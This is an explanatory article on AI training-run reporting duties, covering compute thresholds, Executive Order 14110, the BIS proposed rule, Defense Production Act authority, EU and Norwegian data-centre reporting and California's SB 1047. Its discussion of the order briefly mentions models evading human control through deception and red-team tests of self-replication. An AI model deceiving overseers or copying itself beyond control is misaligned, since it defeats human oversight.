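# Nationality-based and territory-based reporting duties for large AI training runs

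## What is a reporting duty for a training run, and whom can a state bind with it?

A reporting duty for AI training runs legally requires a developer to tell a government that it is training, or plans to train, an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. The United States created one in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), which is no longer in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also administers export rules for AI chips, then proposed a standing version in the Federal Register (2024). The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, also includes a notification duty.

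A reporting duty applies to training runs that use more than a set number of operations, called the compute threshold. A government can impose the duty on developers of its own nationality wherever they train (a nationality-based duty), or on anyone who trains on computers inside its borders (a territory-based duty). The choice makes no difference for an American company training in Virginia, but it matters when that company trains in Norway or when a Norwegian company rents computers in Virginia. The developer's own country is called the home state, and the country where the computers are located is called the host state.

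### Training runs and how to count them

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. In a training run, chips repeatedly pass data through the model, compare its predictions with the data and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. In its proposal, BIS defined a training run broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This covers both the long first phase, called pre-training, and later fine-tuning, in which people's ratings of the model's answers may shape its behaviour.

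The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, usually written FLOP, for floating-point operations. FLOP measures the amount of work, whereas FLOP per second measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. The same chip would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26, the general threshold in the US order.

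Developers can count from the hardware or from the model. For the hardware, the European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that peak the chips achieve. Compute can also be estimated from the model. For a language model, the usual estimate is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, explains that each token takes about six operations per weight, about two to pass it forward through the model and about four to work backward and correct the weights.

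Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware count for regulators. It is simple, works with any training technique, and does not require the developer to reveal the model's design. The two methods usually agree, and they stay within a factor of two of each other even when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than doing the multiplication. The Commission counts computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the generation of synthetic training data that is not public. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments with synthetic data, and research that produced only lessons for the staff. These exclusions can be large. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released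 models. Drafters must also choose whether to set the threshold per model or per training run. The US order set it per model, while BIS proposed to set it per training run. A developer that trains one model in several separate stages could therefore meet one threshold but not the other.

### An example run

An invented case makes the numbers concrete. A US company, incorporated in Delaware with its head office in California, trains one model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and on average it achieves 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

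10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

A model with a trillion weights, all used at every step, would reach the same total after about 52 trillion tokens. The inputs are all ordinary values. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip close to 10^15 operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision, and the length of leading runs at two to four months. Utilisation is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier calculation.

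This cluster performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so it passes 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, with two months of training still to go. At 20% utilisation it would take 58 days to pass the threshold, and at 60% it would take 19. The finished run is above the threshold in all three cases, and the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows in its own regime would not bring it below 10^26 either. A developer that switched to 8-bit training could cross in roughly half the time, because chips of this class run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision.

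The example run is large by current standards but no longer a record. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Hardware has grown faster than the example suggests. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page updated in August 2026, puts the capacity of that Memphis data centre at the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips. If a developer could use all of them for one run at 40% utilisation, the run would pass 10^26 operations in under three days. The number of reportable models is also growing. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10^26 operations is Grok-3, from February 2025, and the central projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

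The 100,000 chips in the example form a computing cluster, meaning machines networked so that they can train one model together. The chips need the network because they must keep exchanging results as the model's weights change. The White House order defined a large cluster as machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. BIS proposed dropping the single-data-centre requirement and raising the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. Its draft also required a maximum *greater* than 10^20, which the example cluster, at exactly 10^5 × 10^15, would need one more chip to exceed. The training run is reportable whether or not the cluster is, but a duty on clusters and a duty on runs can bind different people, since the owner of the machines may train nothing itself and rent them to a developer that owns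 none.

### Why governments want the reports

The most obvious reason for a reporting duty is to give the government advance notice, so that it can ask questions in the months before a model is released. The White House order therefore covered planned training as well as training under way. In the example, a duty that applied only once the run had passed 10^26 operations would give the government at most 61 days' notice before the run ended. A duty to report planned runs could give much more.

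The order also required developers to report who owns and holds the weights and how they protect them. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Developers also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. The order specifically included results on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or replicate itself.

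BIS gave further reasons in the Federal Register, shaped by the statute it relied on, the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president gather information about industries that support national defence. The agency wanted to know how many US companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military equipment. It also wanted warning of abilities that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might exploit. These reasons apply to different groups of developers, because an inventory of American industry naturally covers American companies, while a model that helps someone build a weapon is a concern regardless of who trained it or where the chips were.

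*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives practical reasons for tying the duty to a count of operations. Compute is a number that others can check and that a developer can estimate before training starts. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, a capable model may need fewer than 10^26 operations, and the duty would then not cover it, whether it was trained at home or abroad.

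### The grounds on which a state may make rules

International law limits whom a state may regulate. A common reference on these limits is the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, a non-binding 2018 summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. Ryngaert (2021) explains in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* that its basic test is a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate, usually shown through one of the established grounds for jurisdiction. Criddle (2024) describes these grounds in detail in *Extraterritoriality’s Empire*. Territory, nationality and effects within the state matter most for training runs.

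A state may regulate persons, property and conduct within its territory. If the example company trains in Norway, Norway can require a report from it, even though the company is American. The United States might also claim a territorial link if engineers in California start and control the run remotely. Under the older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, from 1987, a state could regulate conduct that takes place "wholly or in substantial part" within its territory. It is unclear how much conduct is enough. Ryngaert regrets that the newer Restatement does not define when a territorial link is too weak, and gives the example of a foreign payment that merely clears through a US bank account. Remote control of a foreign cluster is a stronger link than that, but it is also unclear whether it is strong enough.

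Nationality is a simpler basis for a reporting duty than territory. A state may regulate what its nationals do abroad, so the United States can require a US company to report a training run in Norway without showing that any of the work took place in the United States.

The effects ground lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. It could support a rule for foreign developers whose models people use in the regulating state. But a report due before or during training comes before the model has had any effect on anyone. The 1987 text expressly included conduct *intended* to have a substantial effect. A state that wanted early reports from foreign developers would probably have to argue that they intended such an effect, or apply the duty only to developers that offer the model on its market.

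The remaining grounds for jurisdiction fit less well. A state may act against foreign conduct aimed at its security, but an ordinary commercial training run is not aimed at anyone. It may also act when conduct abroad harms its nationals, but this ground requires a harm. Universal jurisdiction requires no connection to the state, but it covers offences such as genocide, piracy and torture.

Two states can both have good grounds to require a report on the same training run. Norway may require one because the chips are there and the United States because the company is American, and neither claim overrides the other. The 1987 Restatement held that international law also required each claim to be reasonable in view of other states' interests. The 2018 Restatement found too little state practice to support that and treated reasonableness as a matter of how US courts interpret US statutes. Ryngaert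 agrees that there is too little state practice, but argues that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality can still restrain a state that claims too much jurisdiction.

Criddle makes a more fundamental objection. He argues that a people has the right to choose the laws that govern it within its own territory, and that a foreign state violates this right when it imposes rules the people never accepted. His examples include EU rules on how Silicon Valley companies deploy AI. The objection largely doesn't apply to a state's rules for its own nationals abroad, provided they keep their full political rights at home. This exception does not fit corporate developers neatly, because companies do not vote. Still, the argument is stronger against a reporting duty on foreign developers abroad than against one on a state's own developers abroad.

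Even where international law permits a government to require reports about foreign runs, its own law must also extend that far. US courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise, so a US agency that wants such reports must have statutory authority to require them.

All of this concerns the power to make a rule, which lawyers call jurisdiction to prescribe. Ryngaert separates it from jurisdiction to adjudicate, the power to apply law through courts and tribunals, and from jurisdiction to enforce, the power to compel compliance. Jurisdiction to enforce is tied much more closely to territory. The United States can order its company to report the Norwegian run and fine it at home for failing to do so, but it cannot send inspectors into the Norwegian data centre without Norway's consent.

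### How a company gets a nationality

People acquire a nationality by birth or naturalisation. A company's nationality depends on which legal test applies, and several are in use.

The most common test of a company's nationality is incorporation, under which a company belongs to the state under whose law it was formed. BIS chose this test for companies in its proposal, where a "covered U.S. person" (its term for those who must report) included any entity organised under the laws of the United States or of a jurisdiction within it. Incorporation is easy to check in a register, but founders can often form a company in a place where they have no staff or machines. A headquarters test depends on where the managers run the business, which is harder to arrange on paper but can be disputed when executives sit in several countries. A control test depends on who owns or directs the company. An ultimate-parent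 test combines the last two, using the headquarters of the company at the top of the ownership chain.

The example company is American on every one of these tests, but whether its operations abroad are American can depend on the legal form of the foreign office. A branch is part of the same legal company, so if a branch in Oslo trains the model, the Delaware company has trained it. The BIS definition expressly included foreign branches. A subsidiary is a separate company that the parent owns but that exists under foreign law. If a Norwegian subsidiary trains the model, the developer is Norwegian on an incorporation test, even if the parent owns every share and the same engineers do the work. On an ultimate-parent test, the developer is still American. The BIS definition did not mention subsidiaries.

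### The possible legal ties

A legal tie is the fact that brings a run under a state's rule. Lawmakers have several to choose from, and can use more than one in the same rule:

- Nationality of the developer: the state binds companies formed under its law, wherever they train.
- Headquarters of the ultimate parent: the state binds every company in a group whose top company has its head office there.
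- Location of the computers: the state binds whoever trains inside its borders.
- Cloud provider: the state binds the firm that rents out the computers, and that firm reports its customer's run.
- Chips: the state allows the export of advanced chips only on condition that someone reports how the buyer uses them.
- Market: the state binds developers that do business there or offer the model there, wherever they trained it.

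## How did the US duty based on nationality work, and what became of it?

Executive Order 14110 imposed the reporting duty on "companies" without specifying their nationality. The Commerce Department first implemented the duty through a survey. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule that would have applied to US persons wherever they trained models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, just under fifteen months after it was issued and before BIS had made the rule final.

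### Executive Order 14110

The order did not bind developers directly. Section 4.2(a) told the Secretary of Commerce to impose two reporting duties within 90 days.

One reporting duty applied to companies that were developing a potential "dual-use foundation model", or had shown an intent to develop one. The White House order defined this as a model trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no labels from people. The model had to have at least tens of billions of weights and work in many contexts. It also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through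 deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still met the definition.

Under the other duty, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including individuals, had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Model developers had to report more items, but not the location of the computers they used. A company that rented a cluster in Norway could therefore have reported every required item about its model without mentioning Norway.

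Nobody can test a model's dangerous abilities before training it, so section 4.2(b) told the secretary to set technical conditions that would decide who had to report. Until then, the interim thresholds were 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The example cluster would pass the lower threshold in about 42 minutes. In *The AI Executive Order*, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted that these conditions do not mention dual-use foundation models, although the required disclosures concern only them. The firm thought the drafters probably assumed that any model above the thresholds would be one.

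The order is much vaguer about which countries' companies it covers. Section 3 defines 33 terms but not "company". The order does use nationality in section 4.2(c), which distinguishes "foreign persons" from "United States" cloud providers. Read literally, section 4.2(a) would cover a Norwegian company training in Norway, which the drafters can hardly have intended. A White House spokesperson described the mandate more narrowly to MIT Technology Review, which Morrison Foerster quotes, saying it would apply to "all future commercial AI models in the US". That could mean models trained in the United States or models sold there. Neither reading depends on the developer's nationality, and the first would exclude an American company's training run in Norway.

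### The survey of January 2024

On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the survey as a pilot for the later rule. The White House announced in January 2024 that companies were already reporting under the order. The law firm Mayer Brown concludes in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) that the announcement probably referred to this survey.

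The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had regulations for such surveys, in Part 702 of the Commerce Department's rules. When it issued them, BIS explained that it uses the surveys to study industries that supply the military. A typical survey covers a company's products, suppliers, finances, employment and research. Everyone who receives a survey must answer it completely and on time, even if they have signed a private confidentiality agreement. But the duty begins only when the survey arrives, so a developer that BIS had not heard of, or had not thought to ask, did not have to report anything under these rules.

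These regulations do not formally depend on nationality. They define a "person" to include any individual, corporation or organised group, without limiting this to Americans. Location can still matter, because BIS may exempt a recipient that has no physical presence in the United States. It may also exempt one that has been in business for less than a year. So BIS could in principle have sent the survey to a Norwegian developer with an office in California, which would have been required to answer. If the developer had no American office, BIS would have had to decide whether to require a response.

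### What the proposed rule required

The rule proposed in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024 would have added section 702.7 to the same regulations. The main change was that developers would have to report without being asked. A covered U.S. person would have to email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out either of two "applicable activities" or planned to do so within six months.

The first activity was "conducting any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations. The run did not have to produce a dual-use foundation model, although BIS's later questions would mostly concern such models. BIS left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. Under a note to the rule, multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations; counting them as one could halve the total.

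The second activity was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS specified that the maximum must be "without sparsity", a technique in which chips skip some multiplications by zero and so appear faster. Using a speed that assumes sparsity, Morrison Foerster had calculated that about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the order's threshold. Without sparsity, the figure is about 100,000. The proposal was also narrower than the order because it covered only those acquiring, building or coming into possession of a large cluster, whereas the order covered anyone who "possessed" one. An owner that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect might not have had to report it.

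The proposal set these deadlines:

| Step | When |
|---|---|
| Notice of runs and clusters | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answers to BIS's questions | Within 30 calendar days |
| Corrected version of an incomplete filing | Within 14 calendar days |
| Answers to follow-up questions | Within 7 calendar days, unless BIS extends the time |
| Confirmation that there is nothing to report | Each of the seven quarters after a notice |

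The six-month outlook gives BIS early warning only when developers plan early. A notice due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15. If the example company planned in March to start its run on June 1, BIS would learn of the run 47 days before it started. If the company instead decided on April 20 and started on May 1, its next notice would be due on July 15, day 75 of a 90-day run. The run would have passed 10^26 operations at the end of May. Even if BIS sent its questions on July 15, the answers would not be due until August 14, two weeks after the run had ended.

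It was also unclear whether the duty would cover a run that started and finished between two notice dates. A cluster ten times the size of the example's could do the same work in nine days, so this could happen. According to the preamble, the explanation that precedes the text of a US regulation, reports would cover activities that occurred during the quarter as well as plans. But the regulation's own clause on notices mentions only activities planned for the six months after the notice. BIS probably meant to include completed runs, but it would have needed to make the text clearer.

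BIS's questions would have covered the topics in the executive order: training and its protection, the weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. The list did not include the location of a run or of a cluster, although the order had expressly required cluster locations. BIS could still have asked about location, because the list was a minimum. BIS would not have learned that the example company's run was in Norway just from a notice that the company planned a large run.

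At the time of the proposal, BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

The penalties came from the existing regulations. BIS could subpoena a company that failed to answer, then ask a federal court to order compliance. A person who willfully failed to comply could face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress set that maximum in 1992, and it is tiny compared with the cost of a run above the threshold. The possible prison sentence and the court's power to punish contempt would have been more serious threats, at least for executives within reach of US courts.

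BIS took comments on the proposal until October 11, 2024. It invited comments on every aspect but asked specifically about the quarterly schedule, the storage of sensitive reports and the technical thresholds. It did not ask specifically about foreign sites, subsidiaries or the definition of a covered U.S. person.

### Who was a "covered U.S. person"?

The definition has four categories:

- US citizens.
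- Lawful permanent residents of the United States.
- Entities organised under the laws of the United States or any jurisdiction within it, "including foreign branches".
- "Any person (individual) located in the United States".

The first three categories apply to a person or company anywhere in the world. The fourth depends on where an individual is, regardless of where the computers are.

The two applicable activities have no territorial limit either. The proposal covers "any" training run above the threshold and does not require the cluster to be in the United States. The Delaware company in the example is a covered U.S. person, so it must report a covered run in Norway, even if its Oslo branch does the work. If the company builds its own cluster in Norway, it must report that too.

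A run by a Norwegian subsidiary is less clearly covered, because the definition does not mention subsidiaries. BIS could argue that the Delaware parent is still "conducting" the run if its own engineers design and control it. The proposal does not define "conducting", so the parent could answer that the subsidiary signed the contracts, controlled the machines and owned the result. This gap exists even when a developer is not trying to evade the duty.

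The definition is also unclear about foreign companies that train models in the United States. Suppose a Norwegian company rents 100,000 chips in Virginia. The company appears to fall outside the rule, even if it has an office there, because it is not organised under US law and the word "individual" in the fourth category seems to exclude companies. Its engineers in Virginia are covered persons because they are individuals located in the United States, but whether they would have to report depends again on what "conducting" means. If it includes operating a run as an employee, they would have to report, and so would an American citizen who does the same work for a Norwegian developer in Oslo. BIS counted only companies when it estimated the number of respondents, which suggests that it did not expect individual employees to report.

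If the owner of the Virginia cluster was an American company, it would have to file a report when it acquired the machines. BIS would then know that the cluster existed, but not necessarily that a Norwegian tenant was using it. Section 4.2(c) of the order dealt separately with foreign customers of American cloud providers.

Whether a company owes a report depends heavily on where it is incorporated. A Delaware subsidiary of a Norwegian company would owe a report for a run in Norway, while a Norwegian subsidiary of a Delaware company would apparently owe none for a run in Virginia. Only the second run would take place in the United States, and the US government would probably find the second easier to investigate.

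Section 702.7 would have joined regulations that let BIS excuse a person with no physical presence in the United States. The proposal did not explain how the two provisions would fit together. If the exemption also applied to questions under Section 702.7, a company registered in Delaware but with all its staff and machines in Norway could have asked to be excused, though BIS could have refused.

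### Could the government use the Defense Production Act for this?

A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to make companies hand over information. The order relied on the DPA, a law dating from the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president require reports from "any person" when he considers them necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The government must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 had already delegated the president's power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS.

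Within weeks of the order, Morrison Foerster asked whether compulsory reports about AI models served "national defense" as the DPA defines it, which includes military and energy production, homeland security, and the protection of critical infrastructure. The fullest argument that they did not is in *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded and that the president could plausibly have relied on it, but argues that the information must serve the rest of the Act, which Mehra believes exists to secure goods and services needed for defence. Past presidents used the Act for military supplies, the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and ventilators and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mehra argues that AI, by contrast, was not scarce, and that the order dealt more with speculative harms and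 future regulation than with supply.

Mehra also expected trouble in court. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Clinton had issued under a broadly worded procurement statute and required a clear connection ("nexus") between the order and the statute's purposes. Judges might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to find that Congress has granted a power of great economic or political significance unless it clearly said so. Mehra thought a narrower order could survive if it addressed specific foreign threats and concrete defence needs.

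The BIS preamble, published four months before Mehra's brief, contains the government's answer. BIS began with products that already use AI, including aircraft, tanks, satellites, radar and cybersecurity software. It then connected the information it sought with steps the government might take for defence, such as stimulating development of more models or investing in countermeasures to dangerous ones. It also cited a finding in the DPA that American industry's international competitiveness affects its ability to support national defence.

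This is a reasonable answer to the argument about scarcity. A study of industrial capability does not require a shortage, and the 2003 amendment expressly allows such studies. Some of Mehra's evidence about the order's aims is also weaker than it looks, because the passages on discrimination, job losses and the labelling of AI content come from the order's opening sections on general policy. Section 4.2(a) itself gives national defence and critical infrastructure as purposes of the reporting duty.

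The preamble is less convincing about the form of the duty. An industrial study usually asks a set of companies about their business at a particular time. The proposal would have created an open-ended system of quarterly notices about future plans, with follow-up questions such as whether a model could replicate itself. BIS could connect those questions to defence investment, but they look more like safety supervision. Mayer Brown expected the reports to help the government decide whether to impose further licensing controls on AI, which supports Mehra's suspicion that the system was preparation for regulation. President Trump revoked the order before any court decided the question.

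The choice of statute probably explains why BIS replaced "companies" with US persons. The preamble refers repeatedly to US companies and the US industrial base. A model that an American company trains in Norway can plausibly count as part of that base, because the company could supply it to the American military. A model that a Norwegian company trains on machines rented in Virginia for three months is harder to count.

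Section 705 itself has no such limit. It covers "any person", and a court can enforce a subpoena wherever that person lives, is found or does business in the United States. BIS might therefore have had the power to include foreign companies training in the United States. Foreign companies training abroad would have been much harder to include, because courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and "any person" may not be clear enough. Requiring an American company to report its training abroad is easier to defend, because the government is regulating that company's dealings with an American agency.

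### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms the date. BIS had not finalised its proposed rule, so it was not binding. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposal, but this makes little practical difference because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Industrial Base Surveys* part still had only its original six sections, ending at 702.6, in June 2026.

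The revocation left the older survey regulations in place, because they rest on the DPA and the 2012 delegation, not on the AI order. BIS could in principle send AI developers another compulsory survey without a new law, as long as the DPA power is still available.

Congress has to keep renewing most of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which complicates that condition. Most DPA powers expired on September 30, 2025, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress later revived them. In December 2025 it moved the expiry date from January 30, 2026 to September 30, 2026, according to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS). A bill described in the CRS's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the date by five years.

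It is not clear whether Congress renewed the Defense Production Act (DPA) before the September 2026 deadline. A stopgap funding law signed on September 2 extended some unrelated powers until December 11, including those for a technology fund and for sharing cybersecurity information (Smith 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The administration has since acted as though the DPA still applies. In October it announced that it would use DPA funding to increase petrol and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). On November 16, according to Newsroom America, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing companies to study barriers to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

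The power to require information may also outlast the rest of the Act. Section 705 gives the president this power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". On that wording, even if the Act expires in September 2026, the power would remain available until September 2028. But section 705 is itself among the provisions that expire, so a company could argue that its two-year extension expires with it, although that reading would leave the extension with very little effect.

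Objections to broad use of the DPA have continued under the new administration. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider idea of national defence to make the DPA a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. If BIS used the DPA to require AI reports again, it would face much the same legal argument as in 2023.

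### The voluntary arrangements of 2026

In 2026 the federal government again sought advance information about AI models, but mainly through voluntary agreements. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

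The order concerns "covered frontier models", which agencies would identify through classified tests of a model's ability to carry out or assist cyber operations. The agencies had until August 1 to develop the tests and the voluntary framework. The tests require a model that already exists, whereas BIS would have asked about runs that had not yet begun. In the example, the government would probably first examine the model after the 90 days of training and might never learn where the training took place. A participating company would be expected to submit a qualifying model whether it was trained in Virginia or Norway. But the Congressional Research Service summary of the order mentions no request for the computers' location and no notice of training runs at home or abroad.

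The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, agencies define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration has gone beyond voluntary review in at least one case, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Both the review and that intervention concern finished models, and neither creates a general duty to report training.

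The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

The accord creates no legal duty to report a training run, whether the computers are in Virginia or in Norway. Companies that have not joined have no duty under it at all. For those that have, the voluntary commitment is weaker than the proposed rule would have been, because it does not by itself let BIS demand answers by subpoena or expose anyone to a fine.

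## What do rules tied to the location of the computers require?

A territory-based duty can fall on the company that owns a cluster inside the state's borders, the company that operates it or the developer that trains on it, whatever their nationality. If the United States had such a rule, the Norwegian company renting 100,000 chips in Virginia would have to report its run, although it would apparently have had no duty to report under the BIS proposal. The regulator would only need to establish that the machines were in Virginia, not where the company was incorporated or who owned it.

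The drafter still has to decide which company should report, because each knows different things. The developer knows what it is training and how many operations the run will take. The cluster's operator knows how many chips the developer has rented and for how long. The owner of the building may know only how much electricity its tenants use. A complete rule would probably require a report from the developer, checked against the operator's records. The closest existing rules mostly apply to operators and are usually meant to save energy or keep data centres secure.

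### The example run as a site

Data-centre rules usually measure a site by its electrical power, so it helps to convert the example run into those terms. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW). *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of computing as a source of national power, uses the same server as its baseline. If cooling and other equipment add 20% to the servers' consumption, the example looks like this:

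| Measure | Example run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000, in 12,500 servers |
| Power for the servers | About 128 megawatts (MW) |
| Power for the whole site | About 153 MW |
| Duration | 90 days |
| Electricity for the servers | About 275 gigawatt-hours |
| Most operations the chips could perform in that time | 7.8 × 10^26 |
| Operations in the training run | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The power figures are upper limits because servers do not always draw their rated maximum. A site like this is still hard to overlook. The law firm Sands' *Data Centre Regulation* puts the electricity use of all Norwegian data centres in 2025 at 2.79 terawatt-hours. The servers in the example could use about a tenth of that in three months.

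### Energy reporting in the EU and Norway

The EU already requires operators to report on their data centres under its Energy Efficiency Directive. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details and applies to operators of data centres in the EU whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kW, whatever the operator's nationality.

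This threshold is low enough to include any site that could plausibly train a model above 10^26 operations. With the servers in the example, 500 kW would power about 390 chips, which would need about 20 years to perform that many operations.

Each operator must report by May 15 on the previous calendar year. The report gives the site's name, location, owner, operator and opening date. It also covers installed power, floor area, energy and water use, waste heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. The operator does not have to name its customers or say what they use the machines for.

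Suppose the example run had taken place in Sweden from June to August 2025. The operator's report would have been due in May 2026, more than eight months after the run ended. It would have shown a very large site with high electricity use, but would have given that use only as a total for the year. A site that trained nothing and spent the year on inference (running finished models to answer users) could have reported the same total.

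The other figures would not have helped much. Server capacity is a score on a standard benchmark, which does not show how many AI chips there are or how fast they train models. Operators report data traffic in exabytes, but the 52 trillion tokens in the example would take up only about 0.0002 exabytes as plain text.

The report may contain even less about customers in a colocation data centre, where customers bring their own servers and the operator sells them space, power and cooling. The operator may need figures from these customers to complete its report, and the regulation allows it to collect those figures through an anonymous internal system.

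The Commission and the host country's government can see the individual reports but must keep them confidential. The public sees only national and EU totals, with sites grouped by size. The largest group starts at 10 MW. A 10 MW site with the example's servers would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations, so even this group would not single out the sites that could do it in a month.

The Commission is now revising these rules, but the 2024 rules continue to apply until the changes take effect. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed a public rating scheme on September 21, 2026, and that the European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise it. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a July draft that would give each site a public label grading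 its energy and water efficiency from A to G. The first labels would appear by August 15, 2027. Data centres that support defence and civil protection would be exempt.

The label would make more information about individual sites public, but not about what they compute. Under the March draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), everything not shown on the label would remain confidential, according to the law firm Philip Lee. The draft's memorandum also proposed dropping the data-traffic figures, partly because some operators had difficulty reporting them. Linklaters notes that the Commission's first review, due by the end of 2028, could consider auditing some of the reported data, which would matter more to a regulator interested in training. At present, a government using these reports would depend mostly on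 operators' own figures.

Norway is outside the EU and has had its own data-centre regulation since January 2025. Sands explains that every data centre with more than 0.5 MW of subscribed electrical capacity must register, so that the authorities know who is behind it, where it is and whom to contact. The authorities can also inspect how data centres manage security, require documents and order changes. If the example company trained in Norway, the authorities could use the register to find the site and a responsible person. They would still have to ask that person about the training run, and it is unclear whether their powers, which exist for security and preparedness, cover such a question.

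### California's duty on computing clusters

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually known as SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that year, would mainly have regulated developers. But section 22604 would have placed separate duties on anyone who operated a large computing cluster. The bill defined a cluster much as the White House order did, and the example cluster would have qualified.

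The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing resources to train a "covered model". Until 2027, this generally meant a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The example run uses 216 million chip-hours, so it would pass the cost threshold at any price above about 46 cents per chip-hour.

The operator needed written procedures to:

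- identify the customer, its means of payment and its business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- check again each time a customer returned for that much computing;
- record the internet addresses from which the customer managed the machines, and when;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

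A California State Assembly committee analysis compared these duties to "know your customer" rules, which are banks' identity checks. The duties applied if a customer used resources sufficient for training, which an operator can work out from a booking, even without proof that the customer was training. Someone who rented the whole example cluster could theoretically pass 10^26 operations in under 12 days at peak speed, or in 29 days at 40% utilisation. Section 22604 did not specify which rate the operator should assume, so a cautious operator would have checked anyone who booked the cluster for 12 days or more.

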